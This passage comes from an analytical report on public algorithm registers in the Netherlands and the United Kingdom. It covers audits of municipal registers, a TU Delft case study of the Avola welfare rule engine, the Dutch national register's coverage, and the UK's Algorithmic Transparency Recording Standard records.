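Floridi's argument about watching is about deterrence, so it could hold even for a register with no visitors. But deterrence depends on officials believing that an entry might expose something embarrassing and that a reader could then cause them trouble. An entry about floating library books is unlikely to expose anything embarrassing, and neither is one that leaves out whatever the official would rather not discuss. Floridi partly anticipated this, writing that openness may not be enough for trust, that residents' feedback should have "real teeth", and that residents should help design public AI services as well as comment on finished ones.

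Cath and Jansen (2021), who had both done fieldwork on technology and government in the Netherlands, replied to him in *Dutch Comfort*. They thought he had praised the registers for their goals rather than how they worked in practice. City departments chose whether to take part, and the eight entries included nothing on welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms have often been implicated in discrimination. Cath and Jansen doubted that the most sensitive systems would ever be added.

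Their main objection was that a register describes a system in isolation from its surroundings. Amsterdam's parking entry described the city's own system but not the commercial scanning vehicles also operating there. Another entry covered a system that monitored whether crowds kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic, but did not mention that the police had been testing facial recognition in the same locations. Someone who relied on these entries could learn about the municipal software and still underestimate how much surveillance there was on the street.

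Cath and Jansen also object on political grounds. They argue that governments automate welfare checks because of prior choices about who deserves help and whom to suspect, and that a technical description makes these choices look like administration. A city also registers a system after deciding to build it, when it is no longer asking whether to use AI at all. Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. During 2021 they also noticed that Amsterdam had taken two entries, including the one on crowd distance, off the register's homepage. The crowd distance page was still online for anyone who had the address, and they could not find out why the city had removed the link.

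Five years later, Cath and Jansen's prediction about sensitive systems looks partly wrong. Dutch cities now list software that helps to decide on welfare, and label it high-risk. Helsinki's register, with its eight chatbots, fits the prediction better. Their objection about surroundings has held up well, since a list of municipal systems still omits the police and private companies, however carefully officials complete it. It is harder to say how much to blame a register for leaving out the question of whether a city needs AI. A city council can debate that with or without a register, and would probably do so better if it knew what the city was already running. Cath and Jansen also called the registers a laudable first step.

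### What the city auditors found

An independent count of risky algorithms by Rotterdam's Court of Auditors gives a rough idea of the register's coverage. The court investigates the city's policies on behalf of the public and the council, and has examined the city's algorithms twice. The first investigation, summarised in Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *Gekleurde technologie* (2021), warned that an algorithm could give biased results through proxies such as low literacy. The algorithm looked for unlawful welfare payments, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. The city had trained it only on recipients who had already been re-examined, so it inherited any biases that had led staff to pick them. Rotterdam withdrew it and introduced new rules for governing algorithms.

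The auditors returned to the subject in May 2024 and identified more than 60 algorithms that might carry risks, some very advanced. That September the city's register had 20 entries, eight high-risk and twelve low-risk. If all 20 were among the auditors' 60, the register covered at most a third of the potentially risky systems. If only the eight high-risk entries were, it covered about 13%. These figures are rough, because the two counts were made a few months apart and may define "algorithm" differently. They are still firmer than any available for Helsinki, because the auditors actively searched for algorithms.

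According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, the auditors also concluded that it was unclear whom Rotterdam's register was meant to inform. The intended audience affects what officials should write. Someone whose benefit application has just been rejected wants to know what happened in their case. An ombudsman investigating twenty such complaints may need test results and the wording of the rules, and a programmer would want even more detail. A paragraph written for all of them is likely to be too technical for the applicant and not detailed enough for the ombudsman.

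Marjolein van Asselt, the director of the Court of Auditors, told the council that internal supervision was weak and that civil servants were settling ethical questions that belonged to politicians. Her criticism resembles the complaint in *Dutch Comfort*, but she wanted the council to set the limits and did not ask whether the city should have algorithms at all. The city submitted a set of political values for algorithms to the council in April 2025. In a governance framework that October, Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) promised to publish all documents on its algorithm governance.

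Utrecht's auditors found similar problems the following year. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025) welcomes the city's public list but judges it too general, and finds the city unclear about which algorithms belong on it. It also finds that staff did not always follow the rules for controlling algorithms. Departments each dealt with risks in their own way and mostly did not monitor whether their measures worked. An entry on the list may therefore describe a safeguard that is city policy but is not applied in practice.

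### Looking closely at one welfare entry

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), by four researchers at TU Delft, examines what an informed outsider could work out from one city's register entry for Avola, the rule engine that Dutch municipalities use. The researchers do not name the city. Its register lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones, and labels each as high or low risk.

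Avola is on the high-risk side. It encodes the legal conditions for welfare benefits as rules, which legal experts have checked. A caseworker uses its output to judge whether an applicant is eligible and makes the final decision, so Avola is both decision support and automated decision-making. The entry describes the datasets Avola uses, the laws it implements, the caseworker's role and how to complain or request documents. It also records that the city carried out one impact assessment on data protection and another on fundamental rights. This is a fuller entry, about a more consequential system, than those for the Helsinki chatbots.

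The researchers recruited eight people. Four worked for the city, three of them on algorithm governance and one as Avola's product owner, who commissions and manages the software. Two worked for a municipal ombudsman, and two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The researchers interviewed the city staff, then drew a preliminary map of how Avola and its oversight fit together. The other four participants filled in surveys and discussed the register in a first workshop.

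Six of the eight then took part in three-hour mapping workshops, held separately for city staff and outsiders. Each participant got a large printed copy of the map and a worksheet with eleven questions. They spent 40 minutes marking what was missing or unclear, and another 40 comparing their notes. The researchers merged the six maps into one and used it for a safety analysis.

The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from the study of accidents in industries such as aviation and energy. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no component is broken. For example, a thermostat beside a hot oven will turn off the heating in a cold house because it gets the wrong information about the house's temperature, even though the thermostat and the boiler both work.

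Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. For Avola, these included denying benefits to someone entitled to them, letting the system's performance deteriorate, and leaving people unable to contest a decision. The analysts then map who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. For instance, a caseworker controls a decision and may learn from a complaint that it was wrong. Next, they look for actions that could be unsafe in bad conditions, such as accepting a mistaken recommendation or failing to ask the developer for a correction. Finally, they combine these into scenarios that end in one of the losses. The workshop participants concentrated on the map, and the researchers did the full analysis afterwards.

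What people added to the map depended on their jobs. City staff added the political role of the aldermen, who had commissioned both Avola and the register and relied on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. The civil society staff added places to complain, including the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked what type of algorithm Avola was. The ombudsman staff added least. One of them pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the whole map, and the other felt that the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power". Their work starts from what has happened to a person, so a diagram of institutions did not help them much.

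The findings rest on only eight participants and one tool. The group included no caseworkers, no applicants and nobody from the company that developed Avola, so the evidence about how caseworkers behave is second-hand. The method also shows how a system could fail, but not how often it does. The sample matters less for judging what the entry left out, because if two ombudsman staff and two specialists in digital rights and open government can't tell from an entry how complaints work, an ordinary applicant probably can't either.

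### What the Avola entry left out

The entry said only "Yes" for each impact assessment. It did not give the findings, the participants or the date, so readers could not tell whether the assessments applied to the current version of the software. Both fields still count towards completion because "Yes" is an accepted answer.

The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations in it, but some of the answers were thin. When asked which error metrics it used, the city had replied that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. According to the same document, the city did not track error metrics, and nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them. A city employee attributed the weak answers to a lack of expertise or resources, which seems plausible. The developer may also have run proper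 tests that the document does not include.

Complaints were another gap. The city passes a complaint to the relevant department and then to the responsible caseworker. Avola also sends incident reports to its developer, but the civil society staff could not tell whether these concerned individual applicants or were just technical logs. If staff settle each complaint separately and nobody compares them, ten complaints with the same cause would look unrelated, and nobody would ask the developer to fix the software.

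The entry stressed that a caseworker has the final say, but it could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. A civil society participant suggested that caseworkers might be short of time, and might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in writing for quality assurance staff to check. Agreeing with the software would then be less work than disagreeing. The researchers did not observe this, and a city could reasonably want a written reason for an unusual decision. But the suggestion shows how caseworkers could have full legal discretion and seldom use it.

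### How old data could lead to a wrongful refusal

An ombudsman participant raised the possibility that the data behind a decision might be out of date, and the researchers built a scenario on this. Avola's checks draw on the national population register and on Suwinet, a system through which Dutch public bodies share data on work and income. For example, an applicant's partner might have moved out in March but still be registered at the same address in May. The software would then count the partner's wages and find the household income too high, even though it applied the law correctly to the data it had.

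The caseworker could still catch the error by asking who lives at the address. However, people tend to trust a computer's output more than they should (automation bias). The researchers think this bias may be especially strong with a rule engine, because staff can see the engine as simply carrying out the law. If the caseworker accepts the recommendation, someone who qualifies for welfare goes without it. The legal experts' check of the rules would not have caught the error, because the rules were correct.

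If the applicant complains, the complaint goes back to the caseworker on the file, who may well correct the error. But unless someone records the cause, the next person with an old address in the system will be refused for the same reason. An applicant whose complaint fails can go to the ombudsman, who might ask how the city turned the law into rules and tested them. The assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment but doesn't describe them, so the ombudsman may not be able to give a useful answer either.

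A civil society organisation could instead take the city or the developer to court, but it would need evidence. It would probably start by requesting the impact assessments under the Dutch freedom of information law. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights organisation, sent such requests to the country's ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Utrecht, and eight missed the legal deadline for a decision. Even a prompt reply would not have included an error rate for Avola, because the city had never calculated one.

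## The Dutch national algorithm register

The Dutch government opened a national register, the Algoritmeregister, in December 2022. Members of parliament had been asking for one since January 2021, the month after the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal published its report. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) runs the register. Ministries, municipalities, water authorities and other public bodies publish their own entries.

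No law requires Dutch public bodies to register their algorithms. Central government bodies have agreed to register certain kinds of system by certain dates, and a ministry that misses a date has to explain itself to parliament but does not risk a fine. Municipalities take part voluntarily.

### What belongs in the register

Every entry falls into one of three publication categories. The December 2025 figures below come from a letter to parliament by Ministerie van BZK (2025), and the 5 June 2026 figures come from Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

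| Publication category | What it covers | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | AI in the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act, such as AI that assesses access to benefits | 31 | 41 |
| Impactful algorithm | Other software with a direct effect on people or businesses, with or without AI | 572 | 653 |
| Other algorithm | Anything else that an organisation decides to publish | 611 | 757 |

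Organisations choose the category and write the entry themselves, and the ministry holds them responsible for its accuracy and completeness. They first have to find out which algorithms they use. The steps Ministerie van BZK described for the bodies under its own authority are taking regular inventories, deciding which algorithms belong in the register, and giving priority to high-risk AI. In 2025 these bodies had 21 entries, 14 of them from the agency for identity data, and the ministry's core department had one.

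At first, a team at the ministry checked each submission before publishing it. Janssen (2023) pointed out the limits of this check in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. The team could catch obvious mistakes, but it could not tell, for example, whether a person listed as reviewing every parking fine ever disagreed with the software.

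Organisations can leave some systems out of the register. In answers to parliamentary questions, Ministerie van BZK gave the examples of an experiment with no impact on citizens or businesses and an AI system whose impact is mainly indirect. Organisations may also omit details that fraudsters could misuse, such as selection criteria, according to DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (July 2026), a government letter to parliament. This exception is reasonable, but the tax authority could have cited fraud concerns to omit the nationality indicator from an entry on its childcare model. The indicator was a selection criterion, and it was the detail the regulator most needed.

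### How the deadline moved

On 15 February 2023, Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation, promised that the register would include information on all government algorithms by the end of that year. At the time of her promise, it listed just over a hundred algorithms from twelve organisations, according to *Beyond transparency*, an article in the magazine *Compact*.

Less than five months after making that promise, the government told parliament on 7 July 2023 that the register would be up to date in 2025, with at least the high-risk algorithms in it, according to a later letter (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). On 1 January 2025, a year after the original deadline, the register had 675 entries. By then, the departments had agreed to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The deadline is now the end of 2026 for risk-selection algorithms in central government,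 which are mostly "impactful" and include software of the same kind as the old childcare model.

The original promise was probably never realistic. Van Huffelen had given organisations ten months to list every algorithm when many did not know which ones they had. *Beyond transparency* estimates that collecting the information for one entry takes several days, because different experts have to supply it and then agree on the text. At three days per entry, a municipality with 20 systems would need 60 working days, or about three months of one official's time.

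It is unclear whether the departments met the narrower target for high-risk AI. The register gained ten high-risk entries between the December letter and June 2026, but these may describe new systems or come from municipalities that had not agreed to the target.

### Growth without a denominator

The register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, an increase of 40%. Growth was fastest in December 2025, when the departments' deadline fell and organisations added 81 entries. The register grew by an average of 54 entries a month from August to December, and by 27 a month from January to May 2026. The ministry wants to reach 1,600 during 2026, according to Digital Government, and the slower pace would be enough.

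The number of affiliated organisations rose over the same period from 471 to 513. These are the "more than 500" organisations in official descriptions of the register's success, but affiliation means only that an organisation has an account. In December 2025, the Ministerie van BZK counted about 500 affiliated organisations, of which 300 had published anything. The others might have been preparing an entry or have opened an account in case they needed one later.

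Neither figure measures coverage, because nobody knows how many systems the Dutch government uses. The register gained 416 entries in those eleven months. If public bodies adopted 600 new systems in the same period, the register could have grown by 40% while covering a smaller share of the systems in use.

More than half of the entries are in the "other" category, which accounted for about 62% of the growth between the December letter and June. Some entries describe systems that are no longer in use, such as Amsterdam's holiday rental model. Several may describe the same product, since each municipality that uses a supplier's software can publish its own entry. There is nothing wrong with these entries, but adding more like them would not show that the register was closer to including the systems that matter most.

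### Three checks from outside

The best available count for judging the register's coverage comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The court asked 70 national bodies to list the AI systems they used or had tried in the previous five years. All 70 replied, naming 433 systems in total. Only 22 of these (5%) were in the register, according to the full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

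This figure makes the register look worse than it was, because only 120 of the 433 systems were in use. Another 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended, and the bodies did not give the status of the remaining five. Not every system had to be registered, and the deadlines were still more than a year away. The register covered at most about 18% of the systems in use, and that assumes all 22 registered systems were among them.

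On the other hand, the bodies may have missed some of their own systems, and the auditors did not check the answers. The auditors also excluded military and national security systems, and AI that civil servants used on their own initiative. They counted only software that learns from data, so the 5% does not measure how well the register covers rule engines.

The bodies classed 30 of their systems as high-risk. The auditors noticed that bodies have an incentive to choose a lower class, because it avoids the AI Act's strict requirements. A lower class also takes a system out of the group that departments had promised to register first. This incentive does not prove that anyone misclassified a system, but outsiders reading the register have little means of checking.

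The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, looked at organisations instead of systems. Its *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (July 2025) reported that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. The same was true of more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies, which carry out public tasks at arm's length from ministers. The regulator presumably compared the register with lists of these organisations. Anyone can repeat such a comparison, and it does not depend on anyone's honesty.

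By June 2026 more municipalities had published entries. The register's dashboard shows that 195 of the 342 had done so. Of the other 147 (43%), 89 had an account but no entries and 58 had no account. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28, while Maastricht and Zwolle, both cities of more than 100,000 people, had none.

An organisation with one entry in the register, or none, may have nothing more to report. Ministerie van AZ, the prime minister's department, finished an inventory in 2024, found one impactful algorithm and published it. A large city, which administers welfare, parking and permits, is much less likely to have nothing to report.

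Bits of Freedom used information requests to the ten largest municipalities to test whether they could account for their algorithms when asked. Only Nijmegen supplied the documents within the statutory four weeks, according to the organisation's summary, *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*. The findings about how cities use algorithms come from the documents of only four municipalities: Amsterdam, Utrecht, Groningen and Nijmegen.

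In those documents, the cities could not always justify using an algorithm. They often applied the most complex and invasive ones to people on benefits, residents of "problem neighbourhoods" and teenagers, mostly for enforcement. Four cities are a small sample, and Bits of Freedom campaigns on these issues. Still, judging by these requests, a city with many entries does not necessarily have the documents behind them in good order. Nijmegen, the only city to answer on time, had four entries in June 2026, far fewer than Amsterdam or Utrecht.

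### Blank fields and thin answers

In August 2023, when the register had about 160 entries, Janssen found that 54.86% of all fields were empty. Utrecht had left 83% of its fields empty and Amsterdam 61%. Almost 89% of entries left the human rights impact assessment field blank, and 98% did not name a supplier, although some of those may have had no outside supplier.

Janssen also tested whether the answers were correct and readable. Some were inconsistent. In one entry, officials answered that the algorithm did not use the population register but wrote in the accompanying explanation that it did. Only a third of the longer texts passed a readability test. The low scores for correctness need careful interpretation. Fewer than 9% of entries passed the test for a valid web address, but almost 89% had no address, so the test seems to have counted blanks as errors. Most of the addresses that officials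 had entered were probably valid.

These figures describe the register when it was small and experimental. It has since grown about ninefold, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the current register. The interior ministry asked the central government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries, and expected the results in the second quarter of 2026. The government's July 2026 letter on algorithms does not include them.

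More recent evidence covers only single fields. In July 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens stated that organisations had carried out a fundamental rights assessment for only 5% of registered algorithms. If this figure comes from the entries, some organisations may have done an assessment without mentioning it. Many systems in the "other" category might not need one. Even so, 5% is very low for a register in which nearly half the entries describe impactful or high-risk systems.

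A completed field can also be uninformative. *Beyond transparency* cites an entry for software that reads licence plates. Officials should use the proportionality field to explain why the benefits justify the intrusion, but the answer was "No, this is an addition to manual enforcement".

The register's form does little to show whether organisations inform the people an algorithm selects for a check. The data protection authority expects organisations that use automated risk selection to test it for discrimination, to involve a person with real influence over the decision, and to tell those affected. When members of parliament asked where the register showed this, Ministerie van BZK pointed to the fields on risk management and impact assessment for discrimination testing, the field on human intervention for human involvement, and the field on the algorithm's purpose for telling those affected.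 An official could easily describe the purpose in full without mentioning whether those people are told, so the gap comes largely from the form's design.

### What the organisations themselves gain

So far the register seems to have helped the organisations that fill it in more than it has helped its readers. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025), an interview study, found that public organisations disclosed information selectively, and that neither watchdogs in society nor oversight bodies found registers useful. But it also found that having to publish could push an organisation to use its algorithms more responsibly. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations.

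This gives some support to Floridi's argument that officials behave better when somebody may be watching, even if nobody is. But the mechanism may be simpler, since an organisation has to find out what software it has before it can fill in the form. According to the justice ministry (Ministerie van JenV), all of the more than 40 bodies under the justice and asylum ministries had carried out inventories by 2025. The bodies' chief data and information officers discussed progress every quarter. Parliament had demanded these plans, so the register is not the only reason for this progress. Bits of Freedom still found poor inventories in the largest cities, although several of them had been publishing entries for years.

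*Beyond transparency* argues that a register's real value is in controlling risks inside the organisation, and that some form of supervision is necessary but need not be public. An internal list could include details that no agency would publish. However, the Dutch tax authority gave the regulator a wrong answer about nationality despite having internal records, and a public entry might have exposed the error.

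### The argument over a legal duty

For several years, a legal duty seemed to be coming. Compact and Janssen both expected one in 2023, and Algorithm Register's website said there would be one. In January 2025, members of parliament asked the government to look into it again.

The regulator argued for mandatory registration that July. It said that the pioneering phase was over now that 1,000 algorithms were registered, and that most public bodies had fallen behind under voluntary registration. It added that the planned European database of high-risk AI would not fill the gap, because suppliers register products there and many simple algorithms that award or recover benefits contain no AI. Bits of Freedom also wants mandatory registration, but only for high-impact algorithms.

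Officials at the interior ministry had already advised against a legal duty to register. In a June 2025 note to the state secretary, Ministerie van BZK's *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), they argued that it would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. The note does not explain why a duty would slow registration. Perhaps organisations would wait for the law to settle what they had to register, or have lawyers check every sentence of an entry.

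State Secretary Van Marum followed the advice and told parliament in a letter of 9 September 2025 that a legal duty was "(not yet)" opportune (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). The ministry would instead turn its guidance on algorithms into standards that an independent IT auditor could check. A municipality's leadership would answer to its council for the auditor's findings, and this would support supervision by the data protection authority. Ministries would continue to report their progress to parliament each year.

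The disagreement is mostly about supervision. Van Marum wrote in the same letter that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision, which also makes a legal duty expensive. Audits would cost money too, and if registration is voluntary, an auditor who finds a system missing from the register cannot force a municipality to add it. A legal duty would make the most difference in the 147 municipalities with no entries, because they could no longer decline to take part.

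A legal duty would do less to address the incentive the Court of Audit identified. If the law covered only high-risk and impactful systems, organisations would have one more reason to class a borderline system as "other". Someone would have to check those classifications, and a law without inspectors might mainly produce more short entries like the one on licence plates. A duty therefore seems worth having only if the government also pays for supervision, but the present arrangement needs supervision just as much.

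The proposal has not become law. The government is studying a different change, to the general law on administrative decisions, which could require more openness about the algorithms behind them. In July 2026, DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid told parliament that the government would wait for the study's results before settling how to inform people in the decisions they receive. It expected to report those results before the end of the year. Central government bodies that use personal data for automated risk selection also have to mention this in their privacy statements by 31 December 2026.

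## The United Kingdom's algorithmic transparency records

In February 2024 the British government announced that its departments would have to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use on the public, a duty that the Dutch government has so far put off. The British duty is set by government policy, not statute. The records follow a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies had been free to use since November 2021, and appear in a repository on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), maintains both.

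In Britain in 2020, an algorithm estimated grades for pupils who could not sit exams because of the pandemic, and it favoured private schools over publicly funded ones. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, cites this as one of the cases that made a transparency standard necessary. It argues that departments could have reduced some of the harm in such cases by sharing information about their tools before using them.

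### What a record contains

Each record has two tiers. The first briefly describes what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. The second covers the technical specification, the data, the risks and the measures against them, and how the organisation bought the tool. The government's Central Digital and Data Office said in *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) that the first tier was for non-experts and the second for people such as academics, journalists and civil society staff.

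Rotterdam's auditors could not tell whom that city's register was meant to inform. The British government considered early on who its records were for. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, the research firm BritainThinks taught a diverse group of citizens about public-sector algorithms, because few people knew much about them, and then worked with the group on a prototype of the standard. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, the government's research found that people might not look for this information themselves, but they liked having it published and wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it on their behalf. If so, a record with few readers could still be useful, provided that one of them knows what to look for.

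The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the fourth version of the template, which separates the data developers used to build a model from the data it works on in daily use. This version also suits large language models and off-the-shelf products better than earlier versions did.

### Which bodies and tools must have records

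The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published ten months after the announcement, sets out which bodies must follow the standard. It covers all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, as well as arm's-length bodies that provide services to the public or routinely deal with it. Arm's-length bodies are executive agencies and other public bodies that work at some distance from ministers.

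According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the government only recommends the standard to the rest of the public sector. English councils and police forces can decline to take part, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own policies. Some bodies publish records voluntarily. Camden Council in London, for example, has one for RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind on their rent.

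A department must publish a record for any tool that has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process affecting the public, or that interacts directly with the public. Scoring or triage within a longer process can count as significant influence, even if an official makes the final decision. The rule is wide enough that it would have covered the Dutch childcare model, which the Dutch regulator did not consider automated decision-making in the legal sense, and the models that sort Canadian visa applications.

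Whether a tool needs a record depends on how it is used, so the same technology can require a record in one office but not in another. The policy gives many paired examples, including these.

| Technology | Record required | No record required |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising paper application forms | Digitising documents for an archive |
| Chatbot | Answering the public on a website | Answering staff questions about IT |
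| Language model | Summarising the public's responses to a consultation | Summarising internal meetings |
| Statistical scoring | Ranking people's priority for a service | Forecasting total demand for a service |
| Face recognition | Checking a passport applicant's identity | Unlocking an official's phone |

Some of the exclusions are questionable. Software that decides whether two records belong to the same person does not need a transparency record if it is used, for instance, to clean up a database. But a wrong match could later affect someone's benefit claim, much as an out-of-date address could in the Avola scenario. The policy also defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms" without explaining how complex they must be. A department could argue that a rule engine is too simple to count, although the Department for Work and Pensions has published a record for a pension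 calculator.

The duty begins when a tool reaches the pilot stage. When a department stops using the tool, it should mark the record as "Retired" so that people whose cases the tool handled can still find it.

### What departments may withhold

A department decides what to publish by considering what it would release if someone requested a full record under the Freedom of Information Act. It removes any details the Act would let it redact, or describes them more generally. If it could not confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing, though the government expects this to be rare.

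Departments may withhold details for reasons such as national security, commercial secrets and the risk that people would game the tool. The government warns them not to rely too much on commercial secrecy, since suppliers who want to sell software for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this much openness. It also recommends that departments write "EXEMPT" and a reason in any field they withhold entirely. Readers can then tell a deliberate omission from a forgotten one, which they can't do with a blank field in the Dutch register.

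The exemption meant to prevent gaming has the same weakness as the Dutch exception for fraud, because it can hide the risk factors a lawyer would need to show discrimination.

### From a handful of records to 136

While the standard was voluntary, few organisations used it, even with help. In the pilot, which began in January 2022, officials gave each team an introductory session and a workshop, helped it with a first draft and then held another workshop on the experience, according to *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022) by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that helped to develop the standard. The first pilot records came out in June 2022. One was from the team behind QCovid, whose algorithms officials had used in 2021 to add patients to the list of people who should shield from COVID-19.

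Only seven records existed in February 2024, when the government made them compulsory. In *How is AI being used in UK government*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker counted just two more before December. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted to the *Guardian* that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about its use of algorithms.

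Departments published another 14 records in mid-December, bringing the total to 23. The tools included several chatbots, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers and a tool that makes job adverts more inclusive. Only one of the 14 tools, used by the Home Office for visitor visas, clearly sorted people's applications. Another record covered a chatbot, not yet in use, designed to answer civil servants' questions about internal HR guidance. The new scope rule did not require a record for it.

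The total then rose from 33 in January 2025 to 59 that May, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reported 125 in April 2026. By August 2026, Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent research project that collected every record from GOV.UK, had found 136 records from 73 public bodies. Growth seems to have slowed from an average of about six records a month between January 2025 and April 2026 to about three a month after that.

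In a parliamentary answer from November 2025, republished online in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the minister Ian Murray reported "over 36" records. This was true, but the Government Digital Service had counted 59 six months earlier. The 36 may come from the same blog post, which mentions 26 recent records from central government and 10 from local government and the devolved administrations. The slip is small, but it suggests that the minister's office may not have been following the repository closely.

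### What the government had finished by the end of 2025

In December 2025, UK government departments met a target in the government's online roadmap for digital services by publishing records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. The target did not include arm's-length bodies, even though the scope rule covers many of them.

This claim could be true even if a tool is missing from the repository. The department may have overlooked the tool when it surveyed its software, or started using it in April 2025. The tool could also belong to an agency. The prison and probation service, for instance, is an arm's-length body, and the policy's examples of tools that need a record include one that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee.

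Suppose a department had 20 in-scope tools in March 2025 but found only 12 of them. By December it had added five more, and its agencies had ten. It could meet the target with records for 12 of these 35 tools, or 34%. These numbers are invented, and the real share may be much higher. Outsiders cannot calculate it because the roadmap does not give the number of tools departments identified.

The roadmap nevertheless describes the result as "a full picture of how data and algorithms are used in central government services", which is an overstatement. The target was still worth meeting, because the Home Office, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions all count as departments and make many decisions about individuals. No body has more than six records in Tesseract's collection. Six seems few for Work and Pensions, which runs much of the benefits system, but this is only a guess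 without a count of its tools.

The government does not seem to be planning a fuller official list. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether it kept or planned a register of AI systems, Murray pointed to these records (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

### The list that outsiders made

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, began publishing its own list of automated government tools in February 2023. *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) reports that the list had 41 tools at its launch, when the official records explained only six tools in current use. By October 2023 the charity's list had 55. Its researchers compiled the list themselves for lawyers, journalists and people affected by the tools.

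Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make government AI transparent* later compared the charity's list of 55 tools with the seven official records that then existed. Neither the Home Office nor the Department for Work and Pensions had ever submitted a record. The official repository contained at most seven of the 55 or more tools known from the two lists, or about 13%. This share does not measure how well departments followed the rule, because the charity also lists tools used by police forces and councils, which the rule does not bind.

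The official repository is now more than twice as long as the charity's list was in October 2023, but their contents differ. The official one includes the supercomputer that the Met Office uses for weather forecasts. The charity's entries focus on what someone bringing a challenge would need, such as the factors a tool relies on and what is known about its unequal effects. The charity also flags tools whose effects on privacy or equality nobody has assessed, which a department is unlikely to point out in its own record.

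### The Home Office's visa tool

Outsiders exposed the sorting of visa applications years before the Home Office published a record about it. *UK government AI tools face scrutiny over bias concerns* reports that the department suspended a sorting algorithm in August 2020. The digital rights group Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants had taken legal action over the algorithm, alleging racism and bias.

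The Home Office's record for a visa-sorting tool appeared in the December 2024 batch, more than four years later. The tool, CARS(V), uses what an applicant has declared to estimate how complex a visitor visa application is likely to be, and routes the application accordingly. The Home Office does not explain in the published summary whether the tool replaced the suspended algorithm.

The summary also leaves out which of the applicant's attributes count, and whether nationality is one of them. After the 2020 challenge, an immigration lawyer would probably want to know this first. Such details belong in the record's second tier, but the exemption meant to prevent gaming could let the Home Office describe them only in broad terms.

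A tool of this kind may not have needed a record. Under the scope policy, software that scores a case's complexity and assigns a caseworker to match is an example of a tool that is included only if an assessment finds that it could affect decisions. The Home Office may have found that it could, or may have published the record anyway. A refused applicant can now learn that the tool exists, but not how it rated their application.

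### If a department does not comply

The scope policy sets no penalty for a department that fails to publish a record. Elena Hess-Rheingans, whose job at the Government Digital Service was to get departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that ministerial backing did not make teams submit their records straight away. Her team relied on persuasion and practical help. It worked with departments' chief data officers to find the tools, and in July 2025 it began offering support sessions to other public bodies.

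Parliament can add some pressure. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* criticised the slow progress. The committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, thought that having only 33 records, from too few departments, put public trust at risk. It was also "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector.

The committee asked DSIT to report within six months on how far departments were complying with the standard. DSIT's most senior civil servant was therefore accountable for records that only other departments could write. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports that the official had already conceded to the committee that there was "more to do on transparency". DSIT followed up on the committee's recommendations that November in its *Letter from the Permanent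 Secretary* (2025). The committee also suggested that the Cabinet Office consider placing a senior digital officer in every department and having each organisation describe its progress on AI in its annual report. These reports would be a natural place to disclose missing records, though the committee did not specifically ask for that.

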